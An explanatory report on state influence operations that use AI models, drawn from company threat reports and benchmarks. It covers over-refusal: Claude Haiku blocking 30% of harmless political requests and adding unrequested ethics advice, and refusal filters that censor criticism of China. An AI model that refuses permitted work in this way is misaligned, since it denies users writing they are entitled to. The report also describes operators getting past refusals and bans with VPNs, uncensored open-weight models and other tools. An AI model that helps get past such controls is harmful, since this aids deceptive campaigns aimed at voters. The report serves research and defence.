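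Dark Clark's widest reach seems to have come from forgeries that people took for genuine and passed on. The operators reported that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine. The instructions mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state and whom many Poles also revile. The operators claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs, and that they then placed stories in the Peruvian and Polish press about Ukraine spreading extremism in Latin America. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories had appeared, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

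The other forgeries were simpler. Johnson reports that the operators spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released another recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government publicly denied this. A fact-checking organisation also examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine.

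Johnson connects the rating of five with these fact-checks and official denials, which tend to come when a story has grown too big for the authorities to ignore. The Polish politician's reaction fits the original definition of category five more closely, since a denial spreads awareness of a claim without supporting it. The operation could arguably even be rated six, since it caused concrete action offline if schools really held events because of a forged email. But much of the evidence for the events comes from the operators themselves and from press stories they said they had placed.

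AI contributed little to the highest-rated operation. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI's investigators did not see them using it to create campaign content. However, Antoniuk reports that ChatGPT helped produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. If ChatGPT had refused those requests, the forgeries might have been clumsier or taken longer to make. Refusal would not have stopped anyone from sending an email in the name of a school authority, but a school could have exposed the fake by phoning the authority.

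### How Bogus Bylines got past editors

AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines. Its operators invented at least seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write the emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles published or republished under the false names between July 2025 and October 2026, in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

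Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This qualifies Nimmo's 2024 point that AI doesn't solve the distribution problem. When an editor decides what gets distributed, fluent English can help an operator get published. A well-written pitch may be worth more to an operation than thousands of well-written posts, because it gives access to an outlet's existing readers.

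Bot Mutiny notes that one of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication. Counting such a post as a placement in a news outlet overstates what the operators achieved. The outlet's 2 million Facebook followers also don't show how many people read the articles. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, and the operation's own social media comments attracted so little attention that OpenAI gave them a separate rating of two.

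### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's March 2025 report, *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude*, described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote text for the accounts and decided when each should comment on, like or share a real user's post. It came much closer to managing a campaign than the models in OpenAI's cases, which produced login code and polished work reports.

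The operation's accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, but that doesn't seem to have been the aim. The operation promoted fairly moderate political views through sustained contact, and nobody measured whether this persuaded anyone. Most of the exchanges were probably far shorter than the conversations in the persuasion experiments, and some were only likes, which contain no argument.

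Some of the uses in Anthropic's report of September 2026 are harder still to rate. DiResta describes Iranian state propagandists who had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns and help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, used Claude to produce articles. A doctrine has no audience outside the organisation that adopts it. If it improves later campaigns, the public will see no sign of Claude's part in them, and investigators who look only for AI-written posts will miss it.

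### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only its own users. In 2025, OpenAI linked an operation exposed by Anthropic to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. The operator of No Bell used Google's Gemini for some images. In July 2026, as Lautman recounts, the research group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence organisation with roots in the Wagner Group's network, had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. INPACT did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

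An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers may not appear in any company's reports. For example, a Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister came to light because someone involved also asked ChatGPT to edit a status report. The videos that investigators then found had only single-digit views. It isn't obvious whether unreported operations reach more or fewer people than reported ones. Careful operators may avoid supervised chatbots and reach more people than the careless ones OpenAI catches. But large operations leave more traces, so the undetected ones may mostly be small.

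AI companies' reports can omit successful operations, as DCWeekly shows. Members of the US Congress repeated its yacht story, which meets the scale's definition of category five. Yet the site, which used an OpenAI model, was not among the five operations in OpenAI's first set of ratings. Anyone who relied on those ratings in May 2024 would have concluded that no operation using OpenAI's models had broken through. The yacht story spread as a planted fabrication, so DCWeekly is better evidence that the reports are incomplete than it is against the view that AI text alone brings little reach.

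OpenAI also rates the operations itself, and it has reasons to rate them low, which suggests that its product does little harm, or high, which makes the ban look more valuable. Outsiders can check a rating only if they can find the content. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the Bogus Bylines articles, though NPR's reporters identified two of them. Even if all the evidence were public, investigators could disagree about whether an unreviewed community post counts as mainstream news or how many real followers make an audience.

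Public follower counts can also be misleading. Most of Vague Focus's accounts had small followings, but one, which posed as a news outlet on X, had 17,000 followers. It was created in 2014, posted for three days, and then went silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considered this pattern typical of accounts that an operator has taken over from someone else. If so, the followers had signed up for something different and may not have been active for years.

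Operators exaggerate in their own reports because they have an incentive to claim success to a superior or a client. Some of Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also took credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Researchers had previously linked that story to Politology, and OpenAI could not tell whether Dark Clark belonged to the same organisation or was falsely claiming its work. OpenAI therefore looked for public evidence of what the operators claimed, such as the articles in the Polish press.

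This method gives only a lower limit on an operation's reach, because it covers articles and public posts but not private messages, closed groups or meetings with local politicians. Vague Focus also tried to trick individuals into giving up information, and OpenAI had too little evidence to assess the results. The operation's rating of low two therefore applies only to its public activity.

### AI videos in wartime

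The evidence for limited reach comes from covert operations, but AI content can spread much further in other conditions. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found a wave of AI-generated videos that exaggerated Iran's military success. The three most-viewed fake videos it identified had more than 100 million views combined, hundreds of times as many as Fish Food's most successful tweet.

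The demand was unusual because millions of people were searching for pictures of an event that few could film, and a spectacular clip could spread without a credible source. Some of the accounts spreading the videos had no obvious connection to the Iranian government and may simply have wanted followers or advertising money, so this isn't evidence that covert state campaigns had found an audience of that size. It does show that a state could get AI content to a very large public during a crisis, and that ratings of covert campaigns in quieter times are a poor guide to how much of it people will see during one.

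A government can also post AI-generated videos from its own accounts. This is open propaganda, so an assessment limited to hidden campaigns would not count any of the views those videos receive.

### Reach and effect

The best evidence on whether people who see an operation's posts change their minds predates language models. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the survey answers of almost 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. Because the same people had answered before and after, the researchers could check whether those who saw more Russian posts changed their answers more.

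The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts' posts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting. This may be partly because 1% of the users accounted for 70% of all exposures, and exposure was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans, many of whom already agreed with what they were reading. The users also saw far more posts from American news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

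The concentration is a reason to be cautious about view counts in particular. If Fish Food's audience resembled the American one, its 150,000 views went mostly to people who had chosen to follow a sympathetic account and would see many similar posts that week. An opinion piece in a regional newspaper might reach fewer people overall but more undecided ones.

The study covered only Twitter, although the Internet Research Agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram, and its sample was too small to rule out an effect that might matter in a very close election. It did not test whether the public argument about Russian interference damaged trust in the election result. It also concerns posts that people scrolled past, which differ from an AI-run account that answers a voter's objections for several minutes. No comparable study has followed people who had such conversations in a real campaign.

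## Model refusals

A refusal stops a piece of propaganda before anyone can post it, without an investigator having to find the operation first. But a propagandist's request often looks like anyone else's, and models differ widely in how they respond. In July 2026 tests, the strictest model promoted 9% of the claims researchers had taken from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns, and the most permissive promoted 91%. The strictest model also fell short on three in ten harmless political posts.

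### How a refusal comes about

An AI company first writes a usage policy that tells customers what they may not do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban deceit, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, among other things. Anthropic's rules forbid deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate, and misleading information about how to vote, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

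The company then trains the model to behave accordingly by rewarding the answers it wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should respond, with examples of good and bad answers.

Two more layers work outside the trained model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation, and Anthropic uses one to reinforce political neutrality. Classifiers are separate programs that scan conversations for signs of a violation and can block a request before the model answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, because the other layers run on the company's servers.

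A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against developers' published rules, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79%, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. Determined users can also sometimes get around refusals.

### Why propaganda is hard to refuse

Some requests are dangerous whoever makes them. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to withhold an exact recipe for methamphetamine whatever reason the user gives. But the harm in a post opposing a river treaty depends on who is behind it. A farmer who expects to lose water could write the same words as a firm posing as such a farmer, and the model usually has no information about the fake account or the client paying for it.

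Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The operator asked for pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, but most of the results looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology after a tip from outside researchers.

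In another of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. The agency had Claude rewrite real news stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. A request for a conservative version of a news story is ordinary, so the deception becomes visible only when somebody compares the requests or finds the websites.

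Claude refused some requests in these operations. It declined when the operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. In a Malaysian case, it identified an invented dossier as material for political defamation. The harm was evident from these two requests themselves, but not from the requests for daily talking points.

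OpenAI's Model Spec restricts persuasion that targets specific people or groups. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is general. It should refuse to write posts that use young British adults' economic worries to turn them against their government, or a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities. If a 41-year-old father asks it to change his own mind about a candidate, it can give him general arguments for the other side but shouldn't tailor them to him, because a user could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate.

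This rule fits the evidence on persuasion poorly. It forbids tailoring, which added very little in the large British experiment, and permits the factual claims that accounted for most of the persuasion. It may still be justified because it protects people whose fears a message would exploit.

The exposed operators often wanted translation and editing. The Model Spec generally allows both when the user supplies the text, on the reasoning that someone who already has a text gains little from a new version of it. This reasoning is weaker for influence operations, because much of what a foreign operator gains from AI is fluent text in the voters' own language. But refusing to translate political texts would also affect a great many people with ordinary reasons for asking.

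### How InfoOpsBench works

Quelle and colleagues built InfoOpsBench to measure how readily models promote claims from current state campaigns. Their monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from sources linked to Russia, Iran and China. The sources include open state media, covert outlets that investigators have attributed to a state, and the accounts of officials and diplomats.

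Software extracts claims, meaning self-contained allegations that would do harm if many people believed them, and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each new claim from 1 to 10 for the harm it would do if it were false and widely believed. A claim that a government is about to introduce nationwide martial law would get a 10. A second model, GPT-5 mini, checks each claim against mainstream news outlets and fact-checking sites. Each week the benchmark draws 50 high-harm claims and puts them to 17 models from eight companies. The scores leave out claims that the checker rates as true.

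Every model receives each claim in four framings. The simplest asks for a social media post, while the most elaborate tells the model to act as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None of the framings mentions disinformation or the claim's source. The models have no web search, so they must judge claims about recent events from what they learned in training.

Another language model, Mistral Small 3.1, judges the answers. It checks whether the answer contains something a user could post, whether the claim is still in it, and whether it warns that the claim is false or doubtful. It also puts each claim that survives into one of three groups:

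- *amplified*, if the model made the claim more harmful, for example by inventing a source or a consequence;
- *preserved*, if the model restated the claim as given;
- *attenuated*, if the claim is still there but most or all of its harmful content has gone.

The compliance rate is the share of answers that amplify or preserve the claim, and the integrity score is the share that do neither. Quelle and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels. The two agreed on compliance in 92.3% of answers and on the exact category in 84.6%.

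### Results for state claims

Integrity scores ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%. The table gives a selection, in per cent of all answers.

| Model | Developer | Integrity score | Amplified | Preserved | Attenuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 91.0 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 86.8 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 74.7 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 13.7 |
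| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 33.4 | 4.2 | 62.4 | 4.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 24.4 | 6.1 | 69.5 | 8.7 |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 9.3 | 62.2 | 28.5 | 6.9 |

Compliance depended much more on the developer than on the size of the model. Mistral's three models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all complied with about 90% of requests, while Anthropic's three models complied with 9% to 13%. A newer model can be less strict than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for Opus 4.8.

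Mistral's models also made many of the claims stronger. In an earlier run, Ministral 8B took a claim from a state campaign and added an accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons. Given the same claim, DeepSeek V3 repeated it at its original strength, while Claude Haiku refused and called the claim a conspiracy theory.

A model can earn a good integrity score without refusing requests. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but in 35.4% of its answers it removed most of the harm from the claim, and in about another 20% the claim seems to have disappeared altogether. This can frustrate a propagandist as much as a refusal would, though a careless one might not notice. OpenAI uses a similar approach for images. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for images of election interference now produce cartoon-like illustrations, which viewers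 are less likely to mistake for evidence.

The models complied most often with the plain request for a post and least often with a request to rewrite the claim. The elaborate framings did not make them more compliant.

Language models may favour answers that resemble their own, so the choice of judge could distort such a ranking. This bias probably doesn't explain the ranking here, since the judge was a Mistral model and Mistral came last. The Decoder reports on a separate benchmark, judged by a Claude model, that tests how well models spot and reject Russian propaganda. Anthropic's models again came top, and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

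### The cost to legitimate political writing

A model could get a perfect integrity score by refusing to write about politics at all. To check for this, Quelle and colleagues gave the models 50 factual, uncontroversial claims about the same countries and topics, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics or that Finland and Sweden joined NATO. They also used 50 well-documented claims critical of China. The table shows how often each model complied, in per cent. The gap is the difference between the compliance rates for harmless and state claims, calculated before rounding.

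| Model | State claims | Harmless claims | Gap in points | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 61 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 56 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 63 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 51 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 29 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76 | 99 | 24 | 92 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 5 | 98 |

The gap measures how well a model tells the two kinds of claim apart. Ministral 14B hardly distinguishes them. Haiku has a larger gap than GPT-5.6 Sol (61 points versus 51), but it falls short on 30% of harmless requests, compared with Sol's 5%, so which of the two does less damage depends on who is asking.

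If 1% of the people who ask for political posts are propagandists, then out of 1,000 requests, Haiku would block about nine of the ten from propagandists and fail to fulfil 297 of the 990 harmless ones. Sol would block five or six of the ten and fail to fulfil about 50 of the harmless ones. Choosing Haiku over Sol would therefore block three or four more propaganda posts and inconvenience almost 250 more ordinary users. The 1% is an assumption, and a higher share of propagandists would favour Haiku.

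The 30% figure overstates the inconvenience in one way. Haiku often wrote the harmless post but added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim but a user can delete. However, the harmless posts covered uncontroversial facts, such as who hosted the Olympics. Real political writing is more contentious, so a cautious model may well hinder it more often. Haiku complied only 55% of the time on the China-critical claims, which appear in mainstream news and human rights reports. A campaigner writing about the mass detention of Uyghurs could find it of little use.

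### Safety or censorship

The China-critical claims were used mainly to find out why Chinese models refuse. They included statements that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and that Taiwan is in effect an independent country. A model that refuses claims because they are harmful should treat these much like other documented facts, while a model that censors will avoid them.

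DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of the China-critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance dropped from 88% to 24%, partly because Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests before they reached the model. Kimi K3's integrity score of 74.7% is therefore hard to interpret. Some of its refusals may reflect recognition of propaganda, and others may come from a filter that reacts to any sensitive subject. The difference matters to defenders because a filter that suppresses criticism of Beijing can shape public opinion on the state's behalf. Chinese origin alone doesn't predict this behaviour, since GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, complied with 92% of the China-critical claims.

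Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, complying more often with the China-critical claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). Quelle and colleagues conclude that the model has no China-specific filter and attribute the 70% rate to broad political caution. That explanation is not fully convincing, since a model that is cautious about politics in general should have complied less often with claims about Tiananmen than with claims about the Olympics.

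### What InfoOpsBench leaves out

All the claims and requests were in English. Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages, where models' safety training tends to be weaker. This is a serious gap because many operators target people who don't read English.

The benchmark also measures only how many posts models will write, not what effect the posts have. A refusal may make no difference, either because nobody would have read the post or because the operator then gets it from a more compliant model.

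Some claims that count against a model may be true, because the checker can make mistakes and removes only claims it rates as true, leaving in those it rates as mixed or unverifiable. Quelle and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how much a model helps a state campaign, and a campaign can also use accurate claims. But a journalist might ask for a post about the same accurate claim, and refusing that request would be a mistake that improves the model's score on the benchmark.

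Selecting high-harm allegations probably makes the models look stricter than they would be in practice, because real operations also produce a lot of milder material. For example, nothing in a competent essay on trade between India and Latin America would give a model a reason to refuse, even if Dark Clark's operators had asked for it.

### DisElect and developers' own tests

An earlier benchmark, DisElect, also found that refusals tend to block legitimate requests. Williams and colleagues describe it in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (*PLOS ONE*, 2025). They put 2,200 malicious requests and 50 harmless election questions to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Half of the malicious requests concerned false voting information, such as a changed polling date in a British town, and the rest concerned invented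 stories about 50 members of parliament. The requests covered four stages of an operation: a news article, a fake account's biography, posts, and replies.

Most of the models complied. The models refused 6.8% of the requests about voting and 12.4% of those about politicians. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than a tenth of either set. The older models also often failed by writing something incoherent or irrelevant. Models that refused malicious requests generally refused some harmless questions too, although Gemini 1.0 Pro answered all the harmless ones.

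The refusals were also politically uneven. All three of the stricter models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the request targeted Labour politicians rather than Conservatives, or women rather than men. If honest users meet the same pattern, refusals hinder right-wing campaigners more than left-wing ones.

When the models complied, their text was usable. In experiments with 2,340 people in the UK, nine of the 13 models produced text that participants took for human writing more than half the time. Refusals were easy to recognise as machine-written, so an operator who posted one without reading it would expose the account.

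The two benchmarks used different requests, so DisElect's low refusal rates don't show that models have since become much stricter. Some of DisElect's requests were very mild, such as one involving an invented story that a politician had approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material looks innocuous.

Developers' own tests give much better results. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of 600 election requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and that Sonnet 4.6 did so for 99.8%. Anthropic chose the requests itself, and the harmful ones included open attempts to get election misinformation. Both models scored lower in simulated conversations that followed an influence operation's tactics step by step, with 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

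Anthropic also tested whether models would plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. A full campaign may be easier for a model to refuse than a single post, because having to create and coordinate false identities reveals the deception. If so, refusals could become more useful as operators hand over more of the work to models.

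### How developers rank the risk

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the most serious risks from its models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's process for managing severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit these criteria. The last two are the most likely reasons, since propaganda is old and its effects usually build up slowly enough for others to respond. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning,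 and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category. Strong persuasive ability no longer triggers that requirement.

Critics disagreed about what the decision meant. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this relieves the developer of its duties. Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite of OpenAI that September and added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks.

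Influence operations have since returned to OpenAI's list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian law. The framework names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and mentions influence operations and election interference. It sets capability levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. Propaganda is hard to recognise from a single request, which supports that argument, though tests such as InfoOpsBench can still reveal large differences between models.

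OpenAI's usage rules have been strict about political content for years. In February 2021, it clarified that customers could not use its models to build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. The current ban covers campaign messages produced or distributed at scale. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to use ChatGPT for internal memos, research, or a speech that a person will deliver, but not for campaign emails, social media posts or chatbots that talk to voters, even if a human checks each message. The rule applies to every user, and OpenAI says it is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

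Anthropic has come to allow more political uses of its models. Before the 2024 elections, it banned all use of them for political campaigning and lobbying. By 2026, it counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil in its tests, and its rules focused on deception.

OpenAI's ban covers an operator's mass-produced posts without requiring proof of deception, but it also stops an honest candidate from using ChatGPT to write a newsletter. Anthropic's rule allows the newsletter and targets deception itself, but the request alone often doesn't show who is behind it. A single ordinary post reveals neither the scale of a campaign nor a hidden sponsor, so both companies also rely on staff and software to track accounts over time.

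## Account bans, regional blocks and the switch to other models

AI companies also restrict who may use their models, because a single request seldom reveals an influence operation. They enforce these access controls through regional blocks, identity checks, monitoring and bans. Operators have repeatedly got round the controls or switched to other tools, and nobody has measured how much having to do so hinders them. The best-documented benefit of the controls is what investigators learn while operators are still using a model that a company monitors.

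### How companies control access

A regional block applies before anyone opens an account. The company's servers check each connection's internet address and reject those from blocked countries, such as Russia in OpenAI's case. A VPN gets around the block, as it did for the Burke Institute's promoters and, according to Bot Mutiny, for Dark Clark. Anyone can rent a VPN for a few dollars a month, so a regional block mostly stops people who aren't very determined.

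Users who hide their location with a VPN can still reveal it through their habits. In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of accounts that drafted emails to American officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users connected through VPNs, but they wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, although Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones, and worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China.

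Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some developers for a government ID before they could use its most advanced models in their own software. Such checks make it harder to open many accounts or to return after a ban, unless the operator can register under someone else's name. An operation like Dark Clark could ask one of its unwitting employees to register. The checks also deter some legitimate users, including dissidents who have good reason not to give their names.

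Monitoring means looking for patterns of behaviour across many conversations, and OpenAI says it focuses on these rather than on isolated interactions with a model. A user who requests batches of comments about a politician every morning, in a language they don't seem to speak, deserves a closer look. The drawback is that a company's staff and software may also examine the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

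Investigators close an account once they are satisfied that it belongs to an operation. By then the operator has usually got some use out of the model, and may come back. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, in August 2024, and its June 2025 report lists Storm-2035 as a repeat offender. The actor behind A2Z reappeared in an operation that used Claude, which looks like a switch to another model, but the actor may have been using both models all along.

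Companies can limit this kind of move by sharing leads. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a tip from Meta, which could see the fake Facebook pages but not the ChatGPT account used to write for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a similar exchange about fraud, in which WhatsApp supplied the first lead on a group in Cambodia and OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

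### Withheld weights and the release of GPT-2

All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the model's weights (its parameters) on its own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't cut off users by closing their accounts or withdraw the model. A developer can therefore withhold the weights altogether or release a model in stages, starting with weaker versions.

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In February, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news articles and fake social media posts. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, researchers studied how people might misuse GPT-2 and worked on ways to detect its text.

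OpenAI delayed the release of the full-size GPT-2 model for nearly nine months. About six months into the delay, in August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be of much use to propagandists.

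### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes in unusual detail what an operator did after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia.

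The user already had a plan in six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi;
- attack her position on immigration, using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints from supposed foreign residents;
- stir up discontent about the cost of living through fake accounts and real local internet users;
- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- encourage anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China;
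- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing to it until the end of October, when they asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT, keeping all six themes except Inner Mongolia. They claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support and to have launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

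That hashtag was rare enough for investigators to search for, and they found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, alongside memes that linked Takaichi to the far right. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so somebody in the campaign probably used another image generator.

Hardly anyone saw the posts. By late November, no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically got no reactions, and the most successful meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The surviving posts are probably only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

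The refusal did not cause this failure. The operators started the campaign within about two weeks of it, and their other work often failed to find an audience too. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had received more than 300 shares or comments. The refusal may have made the campaign less polished, since the first hashtag was in awkward Japanese and a more idiomatic version appeared only in November. But the platforms were deleting the campaign's accounts, so a better hashtag would not have helped.

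According to the user's reports, operators also ran AI models on their own computers for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim concerns the province's wider effort rather than the Takaichi campaign. The operators may have used a local model instead of ChatGPT to plan that campaign, but they may equally have finished the plan themselves.

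### CopyCop's own server

The evidence that operators run their own models is stronger for CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that the security company Recorded Future identified in March 2024. According to the company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the network used AI to rewrite articles from real news outlets, giving them a political slant. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, very likely created the websites. Researchers have also linked him to DCWeekly, which was using an OpenAI model in 2023.

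By 2025, CopyCop had very likely switched to modified versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, running on its own servers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) bases this conclusion on several pieces of evidence. Dougan spoke at a Moscow event about using an "uncensored" Llama model, and a French television interview showed a script on his screen that called a program for running models locally. One article on a CopyCop site also contained stray model output that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, which roughly fits Llama 3.

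Uncensored models, which have been altered to remove their trained refusals, are easy to find. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 online repositories of modified models and tested 20 of them on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation. The original models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones complied with substantially more.

The switch cost money. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that works with the GRU, built a server for its AI tools to avoid foreign hosting services that would block it. The GRU helped pay for the server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. These costs are trivial for an intelligence service but might matter to a small firm.

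It also left CopyCop with a worse tool. Recorded Future thinks the operators most likely used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions. The operators seem to have struggled to make it produce articles in the format their software needed. Some pages went online with the model's confused replies instead of news, which made the sites easier to recognise as fakes. In January 2025 Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain one.

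Yet the CopyCop network grew, setting up more than 300 websites in 2025 and beginning to publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future found that its stories routinely reached categories three and four on the Breakout Scale.

CopyCop could manage with a poor model because its reach doesn't depend on its AI-written articles. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that the articles had received little or no amplification on social media. As at DCWeekly, they mainly serve as cover for fabricated stories and fake interviews, which pro-Russian influencers then spread. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans in 2025, only six had carried original fabricated material of this kind or been mentioned on social media. A weaker model seriously hampers only operations that need good writing, such as Bogus Bylines, whose articles had to satisfy editors.

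### How far open-weight models lag

Operators who switch today can choose much better open-weight models than the one CopyCop probably used. *Open-weight models*, a running record by the research group Epoch AI, put these models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test in September. In May 2026, Epoch AI found a smaller gap across many kinds of test, averaging four months since the start of the year, or 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

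*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Models may have seen the public questions in training, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

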